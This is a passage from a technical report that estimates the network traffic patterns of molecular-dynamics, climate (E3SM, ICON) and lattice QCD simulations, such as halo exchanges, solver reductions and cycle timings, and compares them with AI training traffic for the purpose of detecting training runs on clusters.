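The ranks can instead keep a thin halo and exchange the atoms' intermediate descriptions after each round, but these can be much larger than positions. In DPA4C, which never sends them, the corresponding descriptions contain 40 to 232 numbers per atom. At 4 bytes per number, the largest takes 928 bytes, compared with 24 for a position. Exchanging descriptions of that size for the halo of 14,000 atoms would send about 13 MB, and the backward pass would return gradients of the same size.

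This is similar to pipeline parallelism, which sends activations to neighbouring ranks and gradients back. If the data were divided among six neighbours, each message would be about 2 MB, within the 1 to 128 MB range that Meta reported for its pipeline messages. An observer who saw only this traffic could mistake the simulation for part of a training job. The traffic lacks the gradient all-reduce between copies of the model, which would involve ranks that are not neighbours in the simulated material.

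So far, message-passing networks scale less well than those with a thin halo. On 1,024 GPUs with 5,832 atoms each, DPA4-Mini, a message-passing relative of DPA4C, ran at 70% of its single-GPU speed per GPU. Li, Xue and colleagues caution that the workloads and software also differed, so the extra exchanges may not explain the whole gap.

UMA, a general-purpose force field for molecules and materials, has a reach of about 2.4 nm, so *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) could not divide the material into bricks with thin halos. Instead, it split UMA's graph of atoms among the GPUs of a node and pooled their memory, which limited the simulation to tens of thousands of atoms per node. Because those GPUs share a node, the exchanges between them can stay on the scale-up network.

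## Climate simulation with E3SM and ICON

A climate model calculates how air, water and heat move around the Earth. Like GROMACS and LAMMPS, it divides space among ranks that swap boundary data. It also combines several programs, such as those for the atmosphere, land and ocean, each with a different time step. A large run therefore repeats several cycles at once, and some of them can repeat at the same rate as those in AI training.

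E3SM, the Energy Exascale Earth System Model, belongs to the US Department of Energy. A partnership of German and Swiss weather services and research institutes develops ICON. Both can now simulate the whole globe with grid cells at most a few kilometres wide, small enough to represent large storm clouds directly. These runs use thousands of GPUs.

### Columns of air and water

The atmosphere is thin compared with the width of the Earth, and many processes act mainly up and down, such as falling rain, rising warm air, and sunlight passing through the layers. Programmers therefore divide only the Earth's surface among the ranks. Each rank holds the complete columns of air or water above or below its patch, so it can calculate these vertical processes without sending messages.

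E3SM's atmosphere model projects the six faces of a cube onto the globe. *Convection-Permitting Simulations with the E3SM Global Atmosphere Model* (Caldwell, Terai and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 3.25-kilometre spacing, in which each face has 1,024 × 1,024 patches, called elements, for a total of 6,291,456. Each element has a grid of 4 × 4 columns, and neighbouring elements share the columns along their common edge. With 128 levels, this version has about 7.2 billion points. ICON covers the globe with triangles. Its 1.25-kilometre version has 336 million columns of air with 90 levels and 238 million columns of ocean with 72 levels.

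Sound waves can cross a thin layer of air in well under a second, so a simple method would need extremely short time steps. E3SM instead solves an equation for the vertical waves in each column. In *A Performance-Portable Nonhydrostatic Atmospheric Dycore for the Energy Exascale Earth System Model* (2020), Bertagna, Larkin and colleagues report that this takes about four iterations on average. Because the columns are independent, none of these iterations requires network traffic. All of the atmosphere model's communication between nodes takes place in the dynamical core, the part that calculates winds, temperatures and the transport of water.

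### The kilometre-scale runs

Climate scientists measure simulation speed in simulated years per day of real time. Multiplying this by 365.25 gives simulated seconds per real second. The table compares the main runs.

| Run | Accelerators | Simulated years per day | Simulated seconds per real second |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3SM dynamical core, 3 km, Summit | 27,600 | 0.97 | 354 |
| SCREAM, 3.25 km, Frontier | 32,768 | 1.26 | 460 |
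| ICON, 1.25 km, JUPITER | 2,048 | 0.09 | 33 |
| ICON, 1.25 km, JUPITER | 4,096 | 0.16 | 60 |
| ICON, 1.25 km, Alps | 8,192 | 0.25 | 92 |
| ICON, 1.25 km, JUPITER | 20,480 | 0.40 | 146 |

SCREAM is E3SM's kilometre-scale atmosphere model, rewritten to run on GPUs. E3SM announced that SCREAM's run on Frontier won the first Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modeling in 2023. E3SM's *Modeling at Exascale* (2025) says that SCREAM's code will become the atmosphere component of E3SM version 4 and that the developers have begun simulating a full decade. At the record speed, simulating a decade would take about eight days.

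*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) reports the ICON figures. ICON includes the ocean, vegetation and the carbon cycle, while SCREAM takes sea surface temperatures as input. JUPITER is a German supercomputer with the same GH200 chips as Alps, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. The timed runs covered only three simulated hours, which took about two minutes on Alps. The planned production run of 13 simulated months would take nearly three days at JUPITER's highest measured speed.

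Scaling tests provide some evidence of the share of time spent on communication, which published speeds do not give directly. ICON ran about 4.5 times as fast on ten times as many JUPITER GPUs, an efficiency of 45%. This loss is not all due to the network, because each GPU also had only a tenth as many columns and so less work to keep it busy. When Klocke and colleagues enlarged the grid and the number of GPUs together by a factor of 64, efficiency stayed at about 90%, so the larger machine by itself reduced speed by roughly a tenth.

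The older Summit test gives clearer evidence that the network is a limit. Increasing the node count from 512 to 4,600 reduced the elements per GPU from 2,048 to at most 228. The dynamical core reached 67% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given, and Bertagna and colleagues report that MPI communication dominated the GPU running time at that size.

### Winds and tracers

The fastest horizontal waves in the atmosphere move at about 340 metres per second. An explicit method, which calculates the next state directly from the present one, becomes unstable if a wave crosses too many cells in one step. The E3SM user guide *EAM's HOMME dycore* therefore ties the length of a dynamics step to the grid, recommending 300 simulated seconds for a spacing of about 110 kilometres and 8.33 seconds for SCREAM's finer grid. In 8.33 seconds, the fastest waves travel 2.8 kilometres, slightly less than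 the spacing of SCREAM's grid.

Each dynamics step has several stages. After a stage, elements that share columns must combine their values there, and if they belong to different ranks, the ranks perform a halo exchange. An estimate of the traffic requires a few assumptions: each GPU has a square block of 192 elements, sends six variables for four columns along every outer edge, and does this five times per step. The block's boundary has about 55 element edges. One exchange then contains

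55 × 4 columns × 128 levels × 6 variables × 8 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB

Five exchanges total 6.8 MB per GPU per step. If the four GPUs in a Frontier node together hold one larger square, about half of this traffic stays inside the node and 13.6 MB leaves it. At 460 simulated seconds per real second, a step takes 18 milliseconds, so the node sends about 0.75 GB/s. Additional exchanges, for example to smooth out noise in the winds, would increase this rate. It is still far below the 36 GB/s calculated for training Llama 8B on Alps.

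Tracers are substances carried by the wind, such as water vapour, cloud droplets and aerosols. SCREAM moves them with a semi-Lagrangian method, which calculates where the air now at a grid point was at the start of the step and takes the tracer values from there. That location may belong to another rank. Winds near the top of the model can reach 200 metres per second, so in a 50-second tracer step the air travels up to 10 kilometres, about the width of one element. The step cannot be much longer, because the air could then come from beyond the halo.

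The older Eulerian method calculates how much of each tracer flows across cell boundaries and requires time steps as short as those for the winds. E3SM version 1 used this method, while versions 2 and 3 can use the semi-Lagrangian method. According to E3SM, the semi-Lagrangian method's tracer steps can be six times as long as the dynamics steps. Upgrading from version 1 can therefore make the tracer cycle six times as long, even if scientists simulate the same weather on the same grid.

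### The ocean's surface waves

Most motion in the ocean is slow, so an ocean model can take longer time steps than an atmosphere model. The exception is the barotropic mode, in which a whole column of water moves together and the sea surface rises or falls. Its waves travel at √(*gH*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *H* is the depth, or about 200 metres per second in water 4,000 metres deep. A wave at that speed crosses nearly ten cells during one of ICON's 60-second ocean steps.

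One solution is to calculate the barotropic mode separately, in short explicit steps. At 1.25 kilometres, each ocean step would need roughly ten or more of these short steps, each with a halo exchange. The messages are small because the calculation needs only the surface height and average current of each column. MPAS-Ocean, E3SM's ocean component, has generally used this explicit method, with an implicit solver as an option. The SCREAM runs used neither because they had prescribed sea surface temperatures and sea ice extent (E3SM, 2023).

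ICON uses the other solution, an implicit method, which treats the new surface heights as unknowns and solves for all of them at once. For constant depth, a simplified equation for the new height *η* is

η − gH(Δt)²∇²η = b

where Δ*t* is the time step and *b* contains values already known from the previous step. The symbol ∇² compares the height in a cell with the heights in the cells around it. Each cell's equation therefore involves only its neighbours, but they in turn depend on theirs, so the unknowns of the whole ocean are linked.

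### One iteration of conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient is a standard method for such systems, which mathematicians write as *Ax* = *b*. Here *x* contains the unknown heights and the matrix *A* describes how they depend on one another. The method improves a guess for *x* by moving it along a search direction *p*. It also keeps track of the residual *r* = *b* − *Ax*, the amount by which the guess fails to satisfy the equations. At the start, *p* equals *r*. One iteration then proceeds as follows:

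1. The ranks swap the values of *p* at their boundaries, and each calculates its part of *q* = *Ap*.
2. Each rank multiplies its entries of *p* and *q* together in pairs and adds up the products. A global reduction combines these sums into one number, *p*·*q*.
3. Every rank calculates the step size *α* = (*r*·*r*)/(*p*·*q*), adds *αp* to *x* and subtracts *αq* from *r*.
4. A second global reduction gives the new *r*·*r*. If it is small enough, the program stops. Otherwise, dividing it by the old value gives *β*, and the next search direction is *r* + *βp*.

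Suppose two ranks each hold one unknown in the equations 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1 and −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 0. Starting from zero, *r* and *p* are both (1, 0), so *q* is (2, −1). The first reduction adds 2 from one rank and 0 from the other, which gives *α* = 1/2. The guess becomes (1/2, 0) and the residual (0, 1/2). The second reduction gives 1/4, so the next direction is (1/4, 1/2). One more iteration reaches the exact answer, (2/3, 1/3).

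The same program on thousands of nodes would still reduce one 8-byte number at a time. Every rank must wait for both reductions, because it needs *α* to update its values and *β* to compute the next direction.

### Why the reductions dominate

Adding nodes reduces the arithmetic on each one but lengthens the chain of messages in a reduction. The next table gives estimates of this effect for three of the four ICON runs, on 512, 2,048 and 5,120 nodes. The estimates assume that each round of messages takes 4 microseconds and doubles the number of nodes whose values have been combined, and that an iteration takes 10 microseconds of calculation on 2,048 nodes. They leave out the faster rounds inside a node.

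| Nodes | GPUs | Calculation | Halo exchange | Two reductions | Total per iteration | Share of reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,048 | 40 µs | 4 µs | 72 µs | 116 µs | 62% |
| 2,048 | 8,192 | 10 µs | 4 µs | 88 µs | 102 µs | 86% |
| 5,120 | 20,480 | 4 µs | 4 µs | 104 µs | 112 µs | 93% |

Using ten times as many nodes would shorten an iteration by only 3%. Klocke and colleagues likewise say that global communication dominates ICON's barotropic solver, with very little calculation between communication steps.

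If a solution took 100 iterations, the solver would need about 11 milliseconds on 5,120 nodes, a small part of the 412-millisecond ocean step at that speed. The actual time is probably longer, because every reduction waits for the slowest of 204,800 ocean ranks and a solution can take more than 100 iterations. Klocke and colleagues expected that the solver could limit ICON on all of JUPITER, but tests of a revised version on fewer nodes made them confident that it would keep scaling.

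ICON's developers also avoid much of the problem by running the ocean on the CPUs while the GPUs calculate the atmosphere and land. They give the ocean enough CPU cores to finish first, so the atmosphere does not have to wait for it. Monitoring only the GPUs would miss the ocean's messages, but counters on the node's network ports would include them.

These messages would add little to a byte count anyway. With 100 iterations on 2,048 nodes, each node sends about 2,200 reduction messages per ocean step, containing less than 20 kB of data in total. A packet capture would show many tiny packets going to partners at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 nodes and so on. Meta's training software uses partners at the same distances for some of its collectives, so a list of which nodes exchange data could look similar, but the packet sizes and volume would differ.

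### Solvers with fewer reductions

Mathematicians have rearranged the conjugate gradient method to spend less time waiting. One variant calculates both sums at the same point and combines them in a single 16-byte reduction. Under the same assumptions, this would cut an iteration on 2,048 nodes from 102 to 58 microseconds.

A pipelined solver goes further by carrying out the next halo exchange and matrix multiplication during the reduction. The iteration then takes about as long as the slower of the reduction and this other work, here 44 microseconds. However, each rank must store and update more arrays, and rounding errors can build up faster.

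Chebyshev iteration calculates its step sizes in advance from estimates of the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues, so it needs reductions only to check whether it has finished. With one check every ten iterations, the average would be about 18 microseconds. However, Chebyshev usually needs more iterations than conjugate gradient, so the whole solution does not speed up by the same factor. Its network traffic would be much more like that of the explicit method, with many small halo exchanges and few reductions.

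The all-reduce algorithm also affects how much network latency ICON can tolerate. *LLAMP* (Shen, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) recorded the messages of an earlier version of ICON on up to 256 nodes of the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint, then modelled how much latency it could tolerate before its running time rose by 5%. On 256 nodes, the limit was 11.4 microseconds with ring all-reduces and about four times as much with recursive doubling. For 256 ranks, a ring needs 510 rounds and recursive doubling needs eight.

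ICON was far less sensitive to latency in another test, where it withstood more than 650 microseconds before slowing noticeably. Its tolerance depends on the number of nodes, and fell when the same simulation ran on more of them because each node had less calculation to do while messages were in transit.

### Coupling and output

The components of a climate model also exchange data with each other because, for example, water evaporates from the ocean into the atmosphere and wind drives ocean currents. In ICON, the land runs on the same GPUs as the atmosphere and exchanges data with it at every atmospheric step. The ocean and atmosphere exchange data only every ten simulated minutes, through a separate program called a coupler, which also converts between their two grids.

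Coupling involves all nodes at about the same time, like the gradient all-reduce, but it transfers little data because only values at the sea surface are needed. If the coupler transfers 15 numbers of 8 bytes for each ocean column, the total is 29 GB, or 14 MB per node on 2,048 nodes. The atmosphere completes 60 steps between two couplings. Even if it exchanged just one variable with one row of neighbouring cells per step, each node would send about 70 MB of halo data over those 60 steps. Coupling would therefore not stand out in the total traffic, but it could still slow the simulation if it made the other components wait.

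Output can be much larger. Restart files are checkpoints of the model's complete state. For ICON's atmosphere and ocean at 1.25 kilometres, they take up 17.5 TB, or nearly 9 GB per node on 2,000 nodes. Selected ranks collect the data from the others and write it to disk, so some of it crosses the network between nodes even if storage has its own network. Klocke and colleagues wrote the ocean's share at 198 GiB/s, which takes about 35 seconds. The simulation pauses during the write, so an observer would see the halo exchanges stop and a long, heavy transfer begin.

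This burst is in the same range as the gradient exchange in the 8-billion-parameter example, which was 30 GB per node, but it happens much less often. If ICON saved its state once per simulated month on Alps, almost eight hours would pass between bursts. ICON produces weather maps and other regular output more often. It can send these to separate output ranks, which write them to disk while the simulation continues, and Klocke and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the halo exchanges.

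### From simulated time to real time

The real time between two repetitions of any cycle follows from the simulated time between them:

real time = simulated time / (365.25 × simulated years per day)

The next table applies this to SCREAM's record run on Frontier, assuming the run used the time steps E3SM recommends for this grid. The interval for radiation is also an assumption. Radiation is the calculation of sunlight and heat passing through the air, and models usually update it less often than other processes because it takes a lot of computing time.

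| Cycle | Simulated time | Real time | Repetitions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 8.33 s | 18 ms | 55 |
| Vertical remapping | 16.7 s | 36 ms | 28 |
| Tracer transport | 50 s | 109 ms | 9.2 |
| Physics, and coupling to the land | 100 s | 217 ms | 4.6 |
| Radiation (assumed) | 300 s | 652 ms | 1.53 |

Vertical remapping returns the model's layers to their standard heights after the air has moved them. The physics step covers processes such as turbulence and rain formation. The project's documentation, from when it was called ACME, also defines the physics step as the interval at which physics and dynamics exchange results.

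None of these cycles repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, the range that a study of power-grid oscillations assumed for AI training, but the radiation cycle is only 2% outside it. At this simulation speed, a cycle falls within the range if it repeats every 307 to 920 simulated seconds. Examples would be calculating radiation every 10 or 15 simulated minutes, or saving a weather map every 10 simulated minutes.

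How often a cycle repeats depends on the speed of the run as much as on the settings. In its first tests on Frontier, E3SM ran at 384 simulated days per day with the atmosphere alone, and the full model was 29% slower. At that lower speed, a radiation calculation every 300 simulated seconds would repeat 0.91 times per real second, near the middle of the range. Optimising the code could therefore move a cycle out of the range without changing the simulated climate.

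ICON's steps can be converted in the same way, using its published settings.

| GPUs | Atmosphere, every 10 s | Ocean, every 60 s | Ocean coupling, every 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.3 per second | 0.55 per second | one per 18 seconds |
| 4,096 | 6.0 per second | 0.99 per second | one per 10 seconds |
| 8,192 | 9.2 per second | 1.53 per second | one per 6.5 seconds |
| 20,480 | 14.6 per second | 2.4 per second | one per 4.1 seconds |

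The average time between ocean steps over a coupling interval falls within the assumed training range on 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs, and just outside it on 8,192. The steps are actually somewhat closer together than this average, because the ocean runs faster than the atmosphere and then waits for it before each coupling.

ICON's coupling occurs every 4 to 18 seconds, which is within the range of iteration times in the real training jobs above (0.84 to 33 seconds). A detector that covered the full variety of training jobs would therefore also have to distinguish them from coupling, ICON's slowest cycle.

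Smaller or coarser simulations can also have a similar cadence to larger, finer ones. With cells 10 kilometres wide, ICON's ocean takes steps of 600 simulated seconds. Klocke and colleagues report that a coupled run on 40 nodes simulated about 800 days per day of computing, which gives 1.3 ocean steps per second. E3SM's dynamical core, with 1-kilometre spacing, performed its vertical remapping at almost the same rate on 2,048 Summit nodes, using 12,288 GPUs.

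A simulation cycle may not be visible in network traffic even if it repeats at the same rate as AI training. Radiation, remapping and most physics calculations work on each column separately, so they appear on the network as short gaps between halo exchanges. The ocean's cycle is more likely to appear as extra traffic. If every ocean and atmosphere variable were exchanged once per step, the ocean would add about a fifth to the halo traffic leaving a node. Reading port counters several times per second might detect this increase.

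An observer with finer data would see several nested cycles. E3SM requires the lengths of its steps to divide evenly, so in SCREAM two dynamics steps fit into each remapping step, six into each tracer step and twelve into each physics step. Training also has nested cycles, since each iteration contains many micro-batches, so nesting alone would not show which program was running. Volume is a better clue, because each SCREAM node would send about 14 MB per dynamics step, whereas each node in the 8-billion-parameter example sent 30 GB per iteration.

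## Lattice quantum chromodynamics

Lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD), a method from particle physics, can send as much data between nodes as AI training does, or more. The molecular and climate simulations described so far send much less. Like them, lattice QCD relies on halo exchanges, but its grid has four dimensions, which makes the boundaries between ranks much larger. A well-tuned program can use about 90% of a network port's capacity while it calculates.

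Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds particles called quarks into protons and neutrons. Gluons are the particles that carry this force. At low energies the usual approximations fail, so physicists replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid with three dimensions of space and one of time. Each grid point, or site, holds values of the quark field, and each link between neighbouring sites holds a 3 × 3 matrix that represents the gluon field. *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software* (Grebe, 2026) reports that lattice QCD has been one of the largest users of public supercomputers for decades, with recent allocations of millions of node-hours per year.

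### Generation and analysis

A project begins by generating several hundred or more snapshots of the gluon field, called configurations. The program makes each configuration from the previous one, so it can't generate them in parallel. To finish sooner, it has to spread one lattice over more GPUs. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal as using about 10,000 nodes efficiently on a lattice of about 256⁴ sites. In the later analysis, physicists calculate quantities such as particle masses from each configuration separately, so many small groups of nodes can share the work.

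Both phases spend most of their time solving systems of linear equations that describe how a quark moves through a given gluon field. On a lattice with 64 sites in each direction of space and 128 in time, such a system has about 400 million unknowns, 12 complex numbers per site. Each equation involves only one site and its neighbours, so the matrix is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero. The program solves these systems repeatedly, with a new right-hand side or a changed gluon field. Wagner (2024), in *Lattice QCD on GPU Systems*, puts the solver's share of the running time at 50 to 90% in generation and 80 to 99% in analysis.

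The largest projects would need about as many operations as training the AI models that compute thresholds cover. For a lattice of 128³ × 512 sites, Boyle and colleagues list estimates of 1,500 and 12,000 exaflop-hours, the higher one for a very fine grid. An exaflop-hour is 3.6×10^21 operations, so these estimates equal 5.4×10^24 and 4.3×10^25 operations. The European threshold for AI training is 10^25 operations.

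### One application of the Dirac operator

Physicists call the matrix the Dirac operator. The solver applies it repeatedly, each time multiplying it by a vector. In the common Wilson form, the program takes the quark field at the eight neighbours of a site, one step forward and one step back in each of the four directions. It multiplies each neighbour's values by the matrix on the connecting link and adds the results. Boyle and colleagues count 1,320 operations per site.

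If each rank holds a block with *L* sites along each of its four dimensions, the block has eight faces, each a three-dimensional array of *L*³ sites. Each time the operator is applied, the rank sends and receives one message per face. The operator uses only neighbours along the axes, not diagonal ones, so the ranks don't have to forward data as they do in GROMACS, and all eight messages can leave at once.

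Of the 24 real numbers at a site (12 complex ones), the calculation in any one direction depends on only 12 combinations. The program works these out before sending, which halves the messages. In single precision they take 48 bytes per site, so a rank sends

8 × L³ × 48 bytes per application

For *L* = 32, each face carries 1.6 MB and all eight carry 12.6 MB.

For a four-dimensional block *L* sites wide, the ratio of boundary sites to all sites is 8*L*³/*L*⁴, or 8/*L*. In three dimensions the ratio is 6/*L*, and the same number of sites gives a much larger *L*. About a million sites fill a cube 100 sites wide, where the ratio is 6%, or a four-dimensional block 32 sites wide, where it is 25%. Strong scaling increases communication relative to arithmetic, because halving *L* divides the arithmetic on each GPU by 16 but the data it sends by only eight.

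Another common form, highly improved staggered quarks (HISQ), also uses neighbours three steps away, so its halo is three layers deep. But each site needs only six real numbers, or 24 bytes. With *L* = 32, a rank sends 18.9 MB per application.

The number of partners depends on how the program divides the lattice. Early versions of QUDA, a library of solvers for GPUs, split it in only one direction. *Scaling Lattice QCD beyond 100 GPUs* (2011) addressed this limitation. Grebe's program for CPUs splits the lattice in two directions. Lattices usually wrap around, so the last site in a direction is next to the first. Splitting such a lattice in one direction gives each rank two partners in a closed ring, as in a ring all-reduce. The halo exchange sends data both ways around the ring. A single ring all-reduce sends it one way, but communication libraries can run several rings in different directions.

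### How full the port gets

Boyle and colleagues measured 10^13 operations per second on nodes with four Nvidia A100 GPUs and four 200-gigabit-per-second ports, or 2.5×10^12 per GPU. They used domain-wall quarks, which stack several copies of the four-dimensional field. The arithmetic and the messages both grow in proportion to the number of copies, so an estimate for one copy gives the right bandwidth. With 32⁴ sites per GPU, one application takes

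32⁴ × 1,320 / (2.5×10^12) seconds ≈ 0.55 milliseconds

The GPU sends 12.6 MB in this time, a rate of 22.7 GB/s. That would use 91% of a 200-gigabit port, which can carry 25 GB/s. It would use 45% of a 400-gigabit port, and a GPU twice as fast would raise that to 91%.

This estimate assumes that all eight faces leave the node. If the node's four GPUs hold a two-by-two arrangement of blocks, a quarter of the data stays on the scale-up network, and a 200-gigabit port would be 68% full. Profiling by Boyle and colleagues gave a result closer to the higher figure. Their program transferred 180 GB/s through the four ports, counting both directions, which is 22.5 GB/s per port each way. The node's total of 90 GB/s each way is 2.5 times the 36 GB/s calculated for training Llama 8B on Alps, where each node has the same total bandwidth.

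The messages can also be as large as those in training. With 16 copies of the field, an application would take 9 milliseconds and each face would carry 25 MB. The main data-parallel transfers in the Nemotron training run were 13 to 27 MB.

Some lattice programs use a smaller share of the network's capacity. *SIMULATeQCD* (Mazur, Bollweg and colleagues, 2023) reports how fast their code applied the HISQ operator on two American supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier. The table converts these speeds into time and traffic, again assuming all the data leave the node. Each Frontier GPU consists of two dies, which the program treats as separate GPUs.

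| Run | Sites per GPU or die | Time per application | Data sent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-wall, A100 nodes, one copy | 32⁴ | 0.55 ms | 12.6 MB | 22.7 GB/s |
| HISQ, 256 A100s, Perlmutter | 32⁴ | 2.6 ms | 18.9 MB | 7.4 GB/s |
| HISQ, 256 A100s, Perlmutter | 24⁴ | 1.0 ms | 8.0 MB | 7.9 GB/s |
| HISQ, 256 dies, Frontier | 32⁴ | 1.9 ms | 18.9 MB | 10.2 GB/s |

Perlmutter has one 200-gigabit port per GPU, and the HISQ runs would use about 30% of each port's capacity. On Frontier, two dies share a port, and the runs would use about 80% of its capacity, or 50% if the eight dies in each node hold a 2 × 2 × 2 arrangement of blocks.

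Limited bandwidth alone doesn't explain the low rate on Perlmutter. Sending 18.9 MB at full speed takes 0.75 milliseconds, and a single A100 needs 0.88 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so perfect overlap could have hidden the transfer completely. The measured time was nearly three times as long. Two programs that solve similar equations on the same type of GPU can therefore differ threefold in the traffic they generate.

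### Reductions in the solver

The HISQ code uses the conjugate gradient method, as ICON's ocean does. The method requires a symmetric matrix, and the Dirac operator isn't symmetric, so the program multiplies by the operator and then by its conjugate transpose. Each iteration therefore contains two multiplications, each with its own halo exchange. It also contains two global reductions, one after both multiplications and one near the end of the iteration.

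These reductions took up most of the estimated time in ICON's solver, but they take a much smaller share here because each GPU does far more arithmetic between them. Suppose 1,024 GPUs are spread across 256 nodes, and each GPU holds 32⁴ sites and runs at the speed of the domain-wall code. A reduction needs eight rounds between nodes, which take 32 microseconds at 4 microseconds per round. Two reductions add 64 microseconds to the 1.1 milliseconds for the two applications, or about 5% of the iteration.

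With 16⁴ sites per GPU, Wagner's target size for generation, the arithmetic for one application would take only 35 microseconds, but sending its 1.6 MB would take 63. An iteration would last about 190 microseconds, with a third of that spent on reductions, and would use about two thirds of the port's capacity. A real GPU would probably be slower, because a block this small can't keep it busy.

Lattice QCD is sensitive to latency as well as bandwidth. Shen and colleagues found that MILC, a long-established lattice program, was more sensitive to latency than ICON or a fluid dynamics code. A network latency of only 20 microseconds could slow it down. In network simulations by Wang and colleagues, a model of MILC on 4,096 ranks sends its neighbours messages of 486 kibibytes, compared with at most 135 kibibytes for their model of LAMMPS.

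### Scaling on current machines

Programs such as MILC and Chroma use QUDA to run their solvers on GPUs. In *O(a)-improved QCD+QED Wilson Dirac operator on GPUs*, Altherr, Campos and colleagues (2025) connected QUDA to another program, openQxD, for the same purpose. Different programs can therefore send messages through the same code.

Weak scaling is usually good once a job spans many nodes. In Mazur and colleagues' tests on Perlmutter, each GPU lost more than half its speed as the job grew from one GPU to 32, but only another 16% from 32 to 256. On Frontier, the speed per die on 256 dies was 93% of that on a single node. *Scaling SU(2) to 1000 GPUs using HiRep* (2024) tested a simplified theory related to QCD on the Finnish machine LUMI and reached 49% of the theoretical memory bandwidth on 16 dies and 40% on 1,024.

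The surface-to-volume ratio limits strong scaling. On Perlmutter, the HISQ operator on a lattice of 96⁴ sites ran only 19 times as fast with 64 times as many GPUs (256 instead of four). With 256 GPUs, each holds a block of 24⁴ sites, and the block's three-layer halo contains the same number of sites. On Frontier, going from 128 GPU dies to 256 made the operator only 15% faster.

A full generation run with Chroma was 40 times as fast on 128 A100s as on 1,024 nodes of Titan, an older American machine with one GPU per node, according to *Review on Algorithms for dynamical fermions* (2024). Wagner's chart of the same program uses a lattice of 64³ × 128 sites, so each A100 held about 260,000 sites, equivalent to a four-dimensional block about 23 sites wide. Boyle, Cossu and colleagues (2022) report a similar result in *Grid*. With their program, 64 A100s in 16 nodes did the work of 1,024 nodes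 of the previous system, and communication overlapped almost perfectly with calculation.

GPUs may outpace the networks that connect them. The machines at Jülich and Edinburgh spend equal time on communication and calculation at about 32⁴ sites per GPU, according to *Algorithms for Domain Wall Fermions* (2022). The paper predicted that within a few years GPUs would become up to ten times as fast, but networks only 1.5 times as fast. In the estimate above, the two times are equal at *L* = 29. With GPUs ten times as fast and a network 1.5 times as fast, they would be equal only at *L* = 194, where the gluon field alone would take about 400 GB per GPU. Developers have therefore looked for solvers that depend less on the network.

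### Solvers that depend less on the network

One approach is to store the fields as 16-bit numbers during most iterations, as QUDA can, and occasionally recalculate the residual in double precision to keep the final answer accurate. In Wagner's example, this barely changed the number of iterations. It roughly halves the size of each message, but also the amount of data that the GPU must read from its own memory, which usually limits the GPU's speed. If the communication and computation times both halve, the port is busy for the same share of the time as before and messages are sent twice as often. A 2018 tuning log in Wagner's lecture gives an idea of how often that is. On older V100 GPUs, one 16-bit application took 126 microseconds with communication, of which the interior of the block took 83.

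Multigrid solvers need fewer iterations than simple solvers, which are slow to remove errors that extend over long distances, especially for light quarks. A multigrid solver transfers these errors to a coarser lattice, where they span fewer sites, and often repeats this on still coarser lattices. *Optimizing Staggered Multigrid for Exascale performance* (2022) reports a tenfold speed-up for light quarks on 144 nodes of the American supercomputer Summit.

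Multigrid also makes the traffic less uniform. Grebe's five-level solver reduces a lattice of 64³ × 128 sites to one of 2³ × 4, or 32 sites. It alternates between large halo exchanges on the original lattice and small, latency-limited exchanges on the coarser lattices. The coarsest lattice was too small to divide among all the processes Grebe wanted to run on Perlmutter.

Batched solvers handle several right-hand sides at once, so the GPU reads the gluon field from memory once for all of them. In Mazur and colleagues' tests, a single A100 ran 4.2 times as fast with 12 right-hand sides as with one. However, each right-hand side still needs its own halo. To sustain that speed on 32⁴ sites, the GPU would have to send 90 GB/s, which is more than three 200-gigabit ports can carry. Batching therefore works best when each problem runs on few nodes.

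Domain decomposition avoids some of the exchanges. The solver treats the field outside a block as zero, solves the equations inside without any messages, and then corrects for the error at the boundaries. *Advances in algorithms for solvers and gauge generation* (2024) describes a version for generating configurations, with blocks as large as a multi-GPU node can process. *Gauge-equivariant neural networks as preconditioners in lattice QCD* (2023) tests a similar shortcut, setting the links between blocks to zero in part of the solver. A program that relied heavily on such methods would have longer quiet periods between exchanges, which could make its traffic look more like the bursts of a simple training job.

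Since version 1.1, QUDA can also let the GPU send halo data itself, as the redesigned GROMACS halo exchange does. In *Strong scaling RHMC on NVIDIA GPUs*, Wagner, Clark and colleagues explain that coordination between CPU and GPU now limits strong scaling because it has not sped up as much as GPUs and networks have. Wagner's chart shows a 2.5-fold speed-up of Chroma, but this combines the effects of GPU-initiated messages, newer hardware and the GPU's matrix units, so the contribution of communication alone is unclear.

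QUDA also tests several ways of communicating on each machine and uses the fastest. The options include copying a whole face in bulk and writing many small pieces directly into another GPU's memory. The same program with the same lattice could therefore produce different packet patterns on two clusters.

Joo, Weinberg and colleagues (2025) studied strong scaling on Grace-Blackwell systems, where NVLink extends across nodes. As with GROMACS, a job that fits within one rack can keep its halo exchanges off the scale-out network.

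### Many small problems on a large machine

Like GROMACS ensembles, analysis jobs can occupy a large machine without exchanging much data across it. In *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025), Clark, Hanlon and colleagues used 10,752 nodes of El Capitan to study the force between two protons or neutrons. A single problem on a lattice of 64³ × 192 sites benefited little from more than eight nodes. They therefore ran 1,344 independent problems at once, each on eight nodes (32 GPUs), using 43,008 GPUs in total.

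The groups shared only the file system and the job scheduler. Flow records would show 1,344 separate clusters of heavy traffic, whereas a single training run has to exchange some data between all its parts. The start of the run could be less distinctive, because up to 192 groups read the same multi-gigabyte input file.

The same method works on smaller machines. In *QUDA-Accelerated Batched Solvers for LQCD Workflows*, Clark, Joo and colleagues (2024) propose running 24 solves as four batches of six, each on its own group of 16 nodes, instead of one after another on all 64 nodes. Splitting the work this way is much less useful for generating configurations, because each configuration depends on the one before. Generation is therefore the more likely source of heavy traffic across thousands of connected GPUs.

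### From iterations to trajectories

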